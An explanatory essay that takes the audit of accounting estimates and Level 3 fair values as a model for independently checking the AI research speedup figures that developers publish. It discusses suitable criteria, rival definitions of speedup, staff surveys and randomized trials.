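# Auditing accounting estimates and Level 3 fair values as a model for attesting AI research speedup figures

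## Accounting estimates, Level 3 fair values and AI speedup figures

An accounting estimate is an amount in a company's financial statements that rests on assumptions because nobody can measure it precisely. Examples are the likely cost of a pending lawsuit and the value of a stake in a business whose shares never trade. Independent auditors give opinions every year on accounts that contain such amounts, and they follow detailed standards in doing so. Companies that develop AI systems have begun to publish figures for how much their use of AI speeds up their own research. These figures have a similar weakness, because they depend on how the research would have gone without AI, which nobody observed. Policy researchers and one of the largest developers have asked for outsiders to examine such figures, and the audit of accounting estimates is probably the most developed practice for checking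 numbers that rest on judgment.

### Audits, attestation and assurance

Managers prepare a company's financial statements. An auditor, an accountant from outside the company, examines the statements and reports to their readers on whether they follow the accounting rules. Auditors focus on the accounts where an error is likely or would do real harm, instead of checking every entry. They gather evidence on those accounts, such as contracts, bank confirmations and payments that arrive after the year end, and sign one opinion on the statements as a whole.

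How much error auditors can tolerate depends on materiality, the size of error that could change a reader's decision. Many auditors start from around 5% of profit before tax. At a company with a pre-tax profit of 100 million, that is 5 million, so a mistake of 200,000 would not ordinarily be material and a mistake of 8 million would. A small error can also be material if it turns a loss into a profit.

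In an attestation, an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, reports on whether a figure or statement meets stated criteria, which are the written definition and rules a reader can judge it against. An audit is one kind of attestation, and its criteria are the accounting rules. Practitioners also attest to figures such as a company's greenhouse-gas emissions, using criteria that specify which factories count and how to convert fuel burned into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Practitioners can't attest to a figure until someone has written the criteria down, because two honest people could put the same company's emissions at one million and three million tonnes if one of them left out the suppliers.

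An assurance report can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state positively, with high confidence but not certainty, that the figure is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does much less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures for plausibility, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. Annual audits give reasonable assurance, and reviews of quarterly accounts usually give limited assurance. The size of error that counts as material can be the same for both.

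### Estimates and the fair value hierarchy

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, an estimate generally involves subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty, and the term also covers a decision to leave an item out of the accounts. Estimation uncertainty is the lack of precision that remains however carefully the company works. For example, a company estimating its loss from a lawsuit can correct its arithmetic but cannot know how the jury will decide.

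Fair value is the price at which an asset could be sold between market participants on a given date. The owner's plans for the asset don't affect it. The PCAOB treats fair value as a form of accounting estimate. Many assets have no market price, so international and American accounting rules sort fair values into three levels according to the inputs used to measure them.

Shares in a listed company are Level 1 because an exchange quotes a price for that exact share. A company that owns 10,000 shares priced at 42 records 420,000 without having to judge their value.

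An interest-rate swap is a contract in which one party pays a fixed rate on some sum and the other pays a floating rate. It is normally Level 2 because nobody quotes a price for the particular contract, but the company can value the remaining payments using the interest rates that markets quote for years ahead.

A stake in a private company is Level 3 because its value depends significantly on unobservable inputs, which someone must estimate because no market data provide them. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a private software business that earns 20 million a year. The managers look at similar listed businesses, decide that a buyer would pay 12 times earnings, and subtract 25% because the stake would be hard to sell, which values it at 18 million. A multiple of 10 and a discount of 35% would give 13 million, and a multiple of 14 and a discount of 15% would give 23.8 million. All three valuations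 use the same earnings, and no trade exists to show which is right. If the managers' fee rises with the value of the stake, they have a reason to prefer the highest valuation. Auditors call a lack of neutrality in such judgments management bias.

A fair value takes the level of its least observable significant input. A swap that runs for decades beyond the period for which markets quote rates can therefore be Level 3, while a similar five-year swap is Level 2. In AS 2501, the PCAOB ranks the risk of material misstatement in the same order, with values based on trades of the identical instrument in an active market carrying less risk than those based on similar instruments or unobservable inputs.

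### The two auditing standards

Auditors in many countries outside the United States follow International Standards on Auditing, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. Its standard on estimates, *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*, replaced an earlier ISA 540 and applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. The IAASB said it revised the standard because business was changing quickly and because it wanted auditors to take a more independent and sceptical attitude to what managers told them.

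The PCAOB rewrote the American standards at nearly the same time. It proposed the new standard, AS 2501, in 2017 and adopted it on 20 December 2018, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, approved it on 1 July 2019. AS 2501 replaced three older standards, on estimates, fair value measurements and derivatives. It applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2020, so for companies that report by calendar year, both new standards first covered the 2020 accounts. The PCAOB was blunter than the IAASB in explaining the change, saying that estimates were becoming more common and larger, that they were among the riskiest parts of an audit, and that auditors had found them hard to audit. It wanted auditors to pay more attention to the riskiest estimates and to management bias.

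AS 2501 gives auditors three ways to test an estimate, and ISA 540 (Revised) has essentially the same three. Auditors can test the company's process by examining its method, data and significant assumptions, which are those that are open to bias or would materially affect the estimate if changed. They can develop an independent expectation, either a point or a range, and compare the company's figure with it. Or they can look at events after the measurement date, such as a sale of the asset, for evidence of its value on that date. They may use one approach or combine them, but under AS 2501 the choice should reflect what they know about how the company arrived at its figure.

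### The half of a speedup figure that nobody observes

A speedup figure is any reported number for how much faster or more productive AI makes AI research. In its simplest form it is a fraction:

speedup = time the research would have taken without AI ÷ time it took with AI

If a developer using AI tools finishes in 12 months what would have taken its staff 24 months without them, the speedup is 2. Calendars and project records can confirm the 12 months, but the 24 is a counterfactual that no record can confirm, because the developer did not repeat the year without the tools. An estimate of 18 months would lower the speedup to 1.5, and one of 36 would raise it to 3, with no change in the documented 12 months. A randomized trial can measure how long a set of small tasks takes without AI, but extending that result to a whole laboratory's year is again an estimate.

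A developer's own past is an imperfect substitute for the missing side of the comparison, which is its progress without AI. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI risk, used this substitute for part of its work when the AI developer Anthropic let it examine internal data in 2026. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Both rates come from observed scores, but the earlier one belongs to a period with different staff and less computing power, and it does not directly show how the past year would have gone without AI.

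METR therefore had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI, and its best guess was about 80%, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If that share is right and the pace has doubled, research without AI's extra help would have run at 1.2 times the old pace, so the speedup from AI is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. This compares the present with a period when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI, so a comparison with no AI at all could give a higher number. The choice of definition matters a great deal. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. That figure and the 1.9 both describe Anthropic in the same autumn.

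### Who publishes the figures

METR's review is an exception, because most figures of this kind come from the developers themselves, who choose the definition, collect the data, do the calculation and decide what to release. Anthropic puts estimates in its system cards, the documents on tests and risks that it publishes with new models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5.

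OpenAI has been more reluctant to name a speedup ratio. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, it reported that its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) for every human workday, and that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August. OpenAI was fairly open about how little this proves. It noted that its computing power had grown over the same period, called its measurements preliminary, and expected overall progress to lag behind these figures. It wrote that AI tools were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but did not say by how much. That is defensible, since agent hours are easy to count and the pace of research without agents is not easy to measure, but it leaves readers without the estimate they would need to calculate a speedup.

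These figures have started to have consequences. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes as two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that the cause is automation of the research rather than, say, more computing power. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold.

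In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how, on 10 November, the company filed an amended prospectus, the document given to investors before a share sale, stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, assessed the new model as still short of the threshold but noted that the assessment was uncertain. Zinner thinks both can be true, which seems right, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus a forecast for the company. Still, the prospectus now contains a speedup judgment a few sections away from audited accounts. The auditor's opinion in such a filing covers the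 financial statements, not claims about the pace of research.

### Why outsiders might check them

Calls for outside checking stem from concern about recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as using AI models to design and build the next, more capable generation with little human intervention. If each generation speeds up work on the next, people have less time to notice problems and act on them. The public learns about these speedups mostly from the AI companies themselves.

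*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, raises concerns about that dependence. It found that empirical evidence on the automation of AI research was "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." Companies have little reason to spend effort collecting the data, may consider what they do collect commercially sensitive, and may pick what to release to attract investment. The report offers disclosure options without settling on one, including a scheme in which the government receives detailed information and the public a general account. It also raises the concern that a strict legal duty could make companies more guarded, with lawyers deciding what to share where engineers had talked informally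 before.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics, from staff surveys to the share of research spending that goes on computing. Some of these would reveal a company's strategy. They rate staff surveys as low in sensitivity and data on how a company divides its computing power as high, and suggest that companies could share sensitive data only with a select group, such as third-party auditors or government decision makers. They also note that outsiders would struggle to verify numbers that companies collect internally, and that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Together with the CSET workshop's point about investors, this means the bias could run in either direction, and perhaps in both at once if a company is trying to win over both shareholders and regulators. Chan and colleagues suggest that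 independent organizations corroborate company results, or run the surveys themselves under a standard protocol.

OpenAI has asked for a version of this too. In *Research acceleration*, it wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Its earlier policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), contains a more specific plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, would develop methods for measuring progress toward RSI and certify independent assessors. Developers would share their measurements, and the assessors would periodically evaluate them by CAISI's methods and report the findings to CAISI. Most of this would be familiar to an accountant, including the written criteria, the preparer and the independent practitioner. But OpenAI conceded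 in the same paper that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress toward RSI, so the criteria, on which the rest of the plan depends, do not exist yet.

METR's review at Anthropic is the nearest thing so far to such a check. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff saw internal scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. They formed their own estimate, so the work is closer to an auditor's independent expectation than to an opinion on a figure that Anthropic had stated under agreed criteria. METR's public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that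 this made the work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show rivals how to go faster.

An outside review can be useful even when some of the evidence stays secret. Readers of a fund's audited accounts never see the valuation model for its private stakes, but they know which standard the auditor worked under, what level of assurance the opinion provides, and that a regulator may inspect the auditor's files. Readers of METR's conclusions have only METR's reputation and the unredacted text to rely on. A private stake may also be sold next year, which would test its valuation, whereas no one can ever observe how much research Anthropic would have done in a year without AI. Which parts of the audit of an estimate could a practitioner still apply to a figure like that?

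## Which speedup is being reported

An auditor must know what an estimate should measure before testing it in any of the three ways. A fund's private stake has a price that a buyer would pay today, a price that the fund paid three years ago, and a worth to a fund that never intends to sell. These can differ by millions, and evidence about one does not show that a figure for another is wrong. The problem is worse for speedup figures, because developers use "productivity uplift" and similar terms for quantities that can differ by a factor of two or more within one company in the same week.

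### Suitable criteria

ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB's general standard for assurance on information other than historical accounts, requires practitioners to check before testing starts that the criteria are suitable and that the report's readers will be able to see them. If either condition fails and nobody can fix it, practitioners should normally decline the work.

The standard sets five tests for criteria. Relevant criteria produce information that helps readers make their decisions, and complete criteria leave out no factor that could reasonably change those decisions. Reliable criteria lead different practitioners in similar circumstances to reasonably consistent results. Neutral criteria produce unbiased information, and understandable criteria produce information that the intended readers can understand. Under the standard, vague descriptions of expectations and judgments of one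 person's experiences are not suitable criteria. A poll that asks staff how much more productive AI makes them, and lets each of them decide what "productive" means, comes close to using such criteria.

ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria are suitable if they are set in law or issued by a recognized body that follows a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. A company can also write its own criteria for a particular purpose, but the practitioner then has to test them more carefully.

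### Fair value as a defined target

IFRS 13, the international standard on fair value, and ASC 820, the American one, both define fair value as an exit price, meaning the price an asset would bring in an orderly sale to another market participant. Auditors could not audit Level 3 values if the rules required companies to report "the value" of an asset without defining it.

The wording settles several points on which two honest valuers could otherwise differ. If a fund buys a stake for 20 million and could resell it for only 17 million, the exit price is 17 million. "Orderly" rules out the price in a forced sale, and the measurement date rules out later news. Because the definition refers to market participants, a company may start from its own data for unobservable inputs but must adjust them if other buyers would use different data.

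The value of a private stake still can't be observed, and managers can argue for a multiple of 10 or 14. But the definition of fair value lets an auditor reject some arguments outright, such as a claim that the stake is worth more to this fund because of a benefit no other buyer would get.

### One dashboard and several speedups

Consider a researcher at an AI developer who works 40 hours a week. This week she spent 4 hours getting an AI agent to build an interactive dashboard for her experimental data. Building it by hand would have taken the whole week, and she would not have done it, because the dashboard was worth only about 8 hours of her usual work. She spent the other 36 hours as she would have without AI.

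*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, separates four possible meanings of a productivity claim.

Current work acceleration is how many times as long the same work would have taken without AI. Her week's work would have taken 36 + 40 = 76 hours, so the figure is 76 / 40 = 1.9.

Serial labor acceleration is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, at every activity including meetings and thinking, for the company to be equally happy without AI. The researcher's week produced 36 hours of ordinary work and a dashboard worth another 8, for a total of 44 hours' worth. Without AI, she would have had to work 1.1 times as fast to match that.

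Parallel labor acceleration is the same measure applied to headcount. It is how many times larger the company would have to be, with equally skilled staff and no AI. Redwood considers a parallel figure much less useful than a serial figure of the same size. More people have to divide up the work and keep each other informed, and some steps have to wait for others. The parallel equivalent of her week is therefore somewhat above 1.1.

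The fourth quantity is the share of work that AI does. If the dashboard is 3,000 lines of code and she wrote another 1,000 herself, AI wrote 75% of her code, but the dashboard took up only 10% of her hours. Redwood thinks such shares are hard to convert into any of the other quantities, and this difference may be one reason.

METR (2026) approaches the same problem through the choice of tasks. It distinguishes uplift on old tasks, which a person would do in a typical day before AI was available, from uplift on new tasks, which the person chooses knowing that AI is an option. Each uplift is the time the tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. A third measure, uplift in value, is how much more valuable the person's output becomes once they can rearrange their time.

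| Quantity | Question it answers | Dashboard week |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | How much faster does AI make the work she did before? | 1.0 |
| Uplift in value | How much more valuable is her output? | 1.1 |
| Serial labor acceleration | How much faster would she have to work without AI to match it? | 1.1 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How much larger a staff without AI would match it? | Somewhat above 1.1 |
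| Current work acceleration, or uplift on new tasks | How much longer would this week's work take without AI? | 1.9 |
| Share of code written by AI | How much of her code came from AI? | 75% |

METR shows that uplift in value should lie between the other two measures if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. Uplift on old tasks understates it because it ignores what people gain by moving toward work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks overstates it because it counts all the time it would have taken to make things by hand, including things nobody would have made that way. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job, like the researcher's dashboard, that people take on only because AI has made it quick and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests.

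The gap between the measures grows as the tools improve. In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on code changes, and AI halves the time a code change takes. Uplift is 33% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, as METR assumes for illustration, it rises by 41%. When METR instead assumes that AI makes code changes five times faster, the figures are 67% on old tasks, 200% on new tasks and 124% in value. The choice of definition therefore matters more as AI improves, and a company's vagueness about it does more harm now than it did two years ago.

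METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found a gap in the same direction. The median reported gain from AI was threefold in speed but 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the wording. METR had expected an even wider gap. The sample came largely from people METR could easily reach, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular laboratory, but the same people answered the questions about speed and value.

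### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic's safety threshold and most of the concern about recursive self-improvement are about the overall pace of AI development. Overall progress speedup is how many times faster AI development goes because of AI, after allowing for limits on computing power. It is usually smaller than the labor figures, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments to run.

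Redwood published a rough conversion. It starts from the idea that if staff worked X times faster and also had X times as much computing power for experiments, research would go X times faster. It then splits the credit between the two:

research speedup = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by X multiplies the result by X. With computing power fixed, the second term is 1, so doubling the speed of the staff speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. A serial labor acceleration of 4 speeds it up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.14.

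The 2.15 figure applies to algorithmic research, meaning better methods for training and running models. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to such research and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up in this model. Two thirds of 2.15 plus one third gives an overall speedup of about 1.75. Overall progress doubles only if algorithmic research goes 2.5 times faster, which requires a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3. Redwood is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. The formula also ignores that discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out.

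The accuracy of the conversion depends on which speedup goes into it. If everyone at a company had a week like the researcher's, the right input would be 1.1 and overall progress would be about 4% faster. Using her current work acceleration of 1.9 instead would give about 28%. Both calculations would be arithmetically correct, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would pass either.

Specialists who use the same formula can reach different targets. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, Kwa estimated a serial speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Using the 0.55 exponent, he concluded that Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress would require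 a speedup of about 3.5, whereas Redwood's answer was 5.3.

The difference is that Kwa considered only research, while Redwood also included larger training runs. Anthropic's wording allows both readings. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the threshold in one place as doubling the pace of "AI progress" and in another as compressing two years of "AI R&D progress" into one.

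### Anthropic's fourfold figure

That system card also prompted Redwood's post. Anthropic had polled technical staff on the productivity uplift they got from the model, and the answers had a geometric mean of around 4. The company wrote that it took this result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model.

Redwood objected that readers could not tell which quantity the 4 described, or how much Anthropic believed it. If it was serial labor acceleration, Redwood's median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3. Redwood thought this reading very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the acceleration was about 1.55. It asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to state what the company and some of its leaders believed about a precisely defined quantity.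 Ideally, it said, a third party would run such surveys the same way at every company.

The card is more careful than the complaint suggests. It gives the baseline as "zero AI assistance". It says that uplift on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same factor, because testing promising ideas at scale takes computing power. It also says that Anthropic does not equate doubling headcount or output per person with doubling progress. Anthropic used the figure of 4 as one step in an argument that AI had not doubled its pace of progress, and estimated the overall multiplier at below 2. If the true serial figure is 4, Redwood's formula gives about 1.75, which is also below 2.

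Anthropic and Redwood disagree about how much uplift it would take to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated about 40, roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood's formula gives 5.3, and implies that an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times faster. Redwood suggested that Anthropic may have meant that its poll, which mostly captured impressions, would have to read 40 before real progress doubled. That could well be right, but then the observed 4 is closer to an uncalibrated reading than to a speedup, and readers can't judge how near Anthropic is to its own threshold. Redwood's complaint seems justified on this point.

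Anthropic has since released more about the poll in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. For its February 2026 risk report, it had also given METR a nonpublic document with the list of questions from its internal survey on model use and details of how it followed up with participants, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This helps the reviewer a good deal but would not satisfy ISAE 3000, which requires that a report's readers also have access to the criteria.

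### What a written criterion would have to fix

A criterion for speedup figures would have to settle at least five matters, and the first is the baseline. Redwood's serial measure compares the present with no AI, or with only the AI of 2020. METR's benchmark comparison at Anthropic used a period in which staff already had some AI help. If the researcher could have built her dashboard in 16 hours with a 2024 chatbot, her current work acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.3 against that baseline. A recent baseline is easier to reconstruct because people remember it and some records survive, but readers who want to know whether AI now drives AI research probably need the older one.

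The criterion must also specify whose work counts. For its merged-code figures, Anthropic counts anyone who wrote merged code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. Kwa points out that if sales staff began writing small programs with AI, they would enter the average and could pull it down, even though nothing had changed in the research teams. He doubts that this matters much, but a METR colleague who commented on his draft was more troubled by the question of whom to include.

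The reported speedup also depends on the method of averaging. A geometric mean of 4 can come from a staff in which everyone is four times as productive, or from one in which half have gained nothing and the other half are sixteen times as productive. The two companies could be moving at very different speeds.

A speedup figure also depends on which activities it covers. Chan and colleagues break AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, so a figure for coding alone covers only part of the work. Redwood guesses a speedup of 1.55 for all work at Anthropic and 1.75 for research engineering.

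A speedup figure also depends on how broadly the activity is defined. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. The estimate assumes that about 11% of work, weighted by wages, gets done five times faster. METR suspects the estimate is too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from the requests people send to Claude, and other work in the same broad category may not speed up nearly as much. If the categories are broad enough and people keep moving toward whatever AI does quickly, a huge speedup on observed requests can come with almost no gain in value.

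How to weight the activities is the dashboard problem, and the criterion would have to specify whether the weights come from the old tasks, the new tasks or value. Value is the most relevant to a reader who cares about the pace of research, but using it requires someone to judge what the work was worth. METR suggests that companies ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be better placed to answer than the individuals concerned.

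Finally, the reported speedup depends on whether computing power is held constant. Kwa works through a case in which a developer's computing power grows eightfold in two years while serial labor acceleration reaches about 3.5. AI would have made research twice as fast with computing power held constant, but research would be 5.1 times as fast with the growth included, and most of the difference would come from buying more chips. The criterion should also specify whether "constant" refers to all computing power or only the part used for experiments, since a company that runs thousands of agents on its own chips has fewer left for experiments.

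A criterion that settled all five might read as follows.

> The serial labor acceleration of a company's AI research in a calendar quarter is the factor by which its research staff would have had to work faster to produce work as valuable as they actually did, without any AI tool released after 2020. The research staff are everyone who spent at least half their paid hours on that research. The factor applies to every activity, the computing power for experiments stays the same, and the company's research managers judge whether the work is equally valuable.

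This would do fairly well on relevance, completeness and understandability. It does not count the dashboard as a week's work, and its single factor for the whole staff avoids the problem of averaging. It is weaker on neutrality, because managers may have reasons to see their teams as fast, and weaker still on reliability, because two honest managers could judge the same quarter very differently. The share of code written by AI is more reliable but less relevant. Any two practitioners with access to the records could agree on it to within a few percent, but readers would learn little from it about the pace of research.

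### Whether the gap can close

Fair value also lacked one agreed definition at first, and accountants audited it for well over a decade before they had one. American companies had to disclose the fair values of their financial instruments from the early 1990s, but the rules contained several definitions until the Financial Accounting Standards Board adopted a single one in 2006, in the standard that is now ASC 820. The international standard, IFRS 13, followed in 2011. The older international definition referred to the amount for which willing parties could exchange an asset, without saying whether that meant the buyer's price or the seller's.

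By that precedent, the lack of a definition is temporary. Redwood and METR have already written definitions that a standard setter could adopt with modest changes, and OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop the methods. In the meantime, a developer can write and publish its own criterion, ideally before it collects the data, so that it can't choose the definition that produces the most convenient number.

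Reliability looks like the difficulty that will last. A valuer of a private business can look at what buyers paid for similar ones, but no developer of comparable size has spent the past year doing frontier research without AI. METR's survey also suggests that careful wording is not enough to make the answers reliable. METR asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and separately what fraction of the value people would have produced without it. The second answer should be roughly the reciprocal of the first, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy.

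Other fields settle comparable problems by convention. METR's three measures resemble a long-standing problem in price statistics, where the inflation rate depends on whether statisticians use last year's shopping basket or this year's. Statistical agencies choose a basket by published rules, and people can use the result without believing it captures everyone's cost of living. Carbon accounting prescribes standard conversion factors for fuel. A standard for speedup figures could likewise prescribe a basket of research tasks and an exponent such as 0.55, so that two practitioners would at least get the same answer from the same data. However, a prescribed exponent could be wrong for every company at once.

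Overall progress speedup is harder to standardize because even its observable half has no agreed unit. When Anthropic compared the recent slope of its own capability index with the earlier slope, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date it used to split the trend. It added that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could also change a model's score. Labor acceleration therefore seems the better place to start, even though Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress. A standard for labor acceleration would have to treat the conversion to overall progress as a separate estimate, with its own assumptions for an auditor to examine.

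## How speedup figures are measured

A company that wants a speedup figure can ask its staff, run an experiment, estimate from its records how long the work would have taken without AI, or count what people and their AI tools produced. An auditor would need to know which method the company used, because each is prone to different errors. Surveys and estimates from records usually come out too high, and the most relevant recent trial probably came out too low. Counts are the easiest to check, but they include no comparison with work done without AI.

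### Staff surveys

Anthropic's first polls, for the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards, each had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR. In March 2026, 130 employees from across the research teams answered the larger poll behind the fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview. The figure in that system card is a geometric mean, and *When AI builds itself*, a later Anthropic article, reports a median that is also around 4. Because the two agree, a few very large answers probably didn't produce the figure.

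According to Anthropic's article, the respondents compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. That restriction should exclude work like the researcher's dashboard. If she followed it strictly, she would answer 1, since AI did nothing for the rest of her week. She could also answer 1.9 for her whole week, or 10 for the dashboard alone. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they now do with AI, which pushes the answers up. Anthropic partly agrees. It expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4, and notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

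METR (2026) was harsher about an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and criticized its small sample, overly coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and in a survey of fewer than 20 people a single answer moves a percentage by more than five points. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An ordinary audit catches errors like the miscounted answer, since finding them only requires comparing the answer sheets with the published summary.

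METR's own survey, which found median gains of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value, is probably the most careful one so far. The sample included 129 academics and PhD students, the largest group, along with 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR worded the question about value in three ways. One version also asked about other years, and its median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. METR checked each person's answers for consistency and removed 10 people whose responses had several serious problems. This is a weak test of accuracy because someone who overrates AI can do so consistently.

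The sample is a bigger problem. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, compared with a far higher share of its own staff and their contacts. METR suspects that people who finish such a survey have often thought a lot about the topic or have unusual views on it. METR's own employees reported lower gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they know about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and adjust their answers. They might also overcorrect, or do work in which AI helps less. A survey of people who have read METR's research could give a different result from a survey of people who haven't, even if AI helps both groups equally.

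METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could see, and it is confident that both overstated the gain. It found the descriptions from another two hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge. An auditor inside an AI company could examine the highest answers in the same way, with much better access to the work.

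Survey answers are probably too high, but nobody knows by how much. METR knows of only one study that both asked people how much AI helped them and measured the effect, which is its own 2025 trial. Participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average. But the trial had only 16 participants, who used early-2025 tools on open-source software, so subtracting 40 points from the answers of Anthropic's researchers in 2026 would be a guess.

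### Randomized trials

In a randomized trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so the two groups should not differ systematically in anything else. Trials are the only method in use that observes work without AI instead of asking someone to imagine it.

Some early trials found clear gains, including two sets summarized in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Peng and colleagues had developers write a small web server in JavaScript and found a 55.8% gain in productivity with an AI assistant. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The second result should carry more weight because it comes from real jobs at large companies. But *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the gain was concentrated among junior developers, and that senior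 developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. Researchers at an AI company are presumably more like the senior developers.

METR's 2025 trial tested sixteen such people, experienced developers working on their own mature open-source projects between February and June 2025. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), which is a speedup of 1 / 1.19, or 0.84. The developers were wrong by about 40 points, so they must have believed that AI was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

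METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with better tools and a larger group of 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The trial covered more than 800 tasks. The developers listed each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took.

AI reduced the time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI probably sped up the developers more than in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for how much more.

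The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One told METR they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks in a month. Five take 4 hours each with or without AI, and the other five take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total time from 120 hours to 30, a speedup of 4. If the developer submits only the first five tasks to the trial, it leaves out the tasks that most affect the result and measures a speedup of 1, and its records don't show that anything is missing. The figure of 4 may itself be too high, because without AI the developer might never have done some of the 20-hour tasks.

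METR thinks the bias is limited, since the withholding seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, but it also thinks its estimate is likely to be a lower bound. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is, and AI looks less useful.

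The time records also became unreliable. Developers who use agents often start one on a task and do something unrelated while they wait. If they record the whole wait, the same hour can count towards two tasks, and AI looks slower than it is. If they record only the minutes they spent on each task, the result depends on how well they remember when they switched. The trial also had developers work on one issue at a time, so it may have missed any gain from running several agents at once. Some developers reported that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how much documentation or testing they did, which a comparison of hours doesn't capture.

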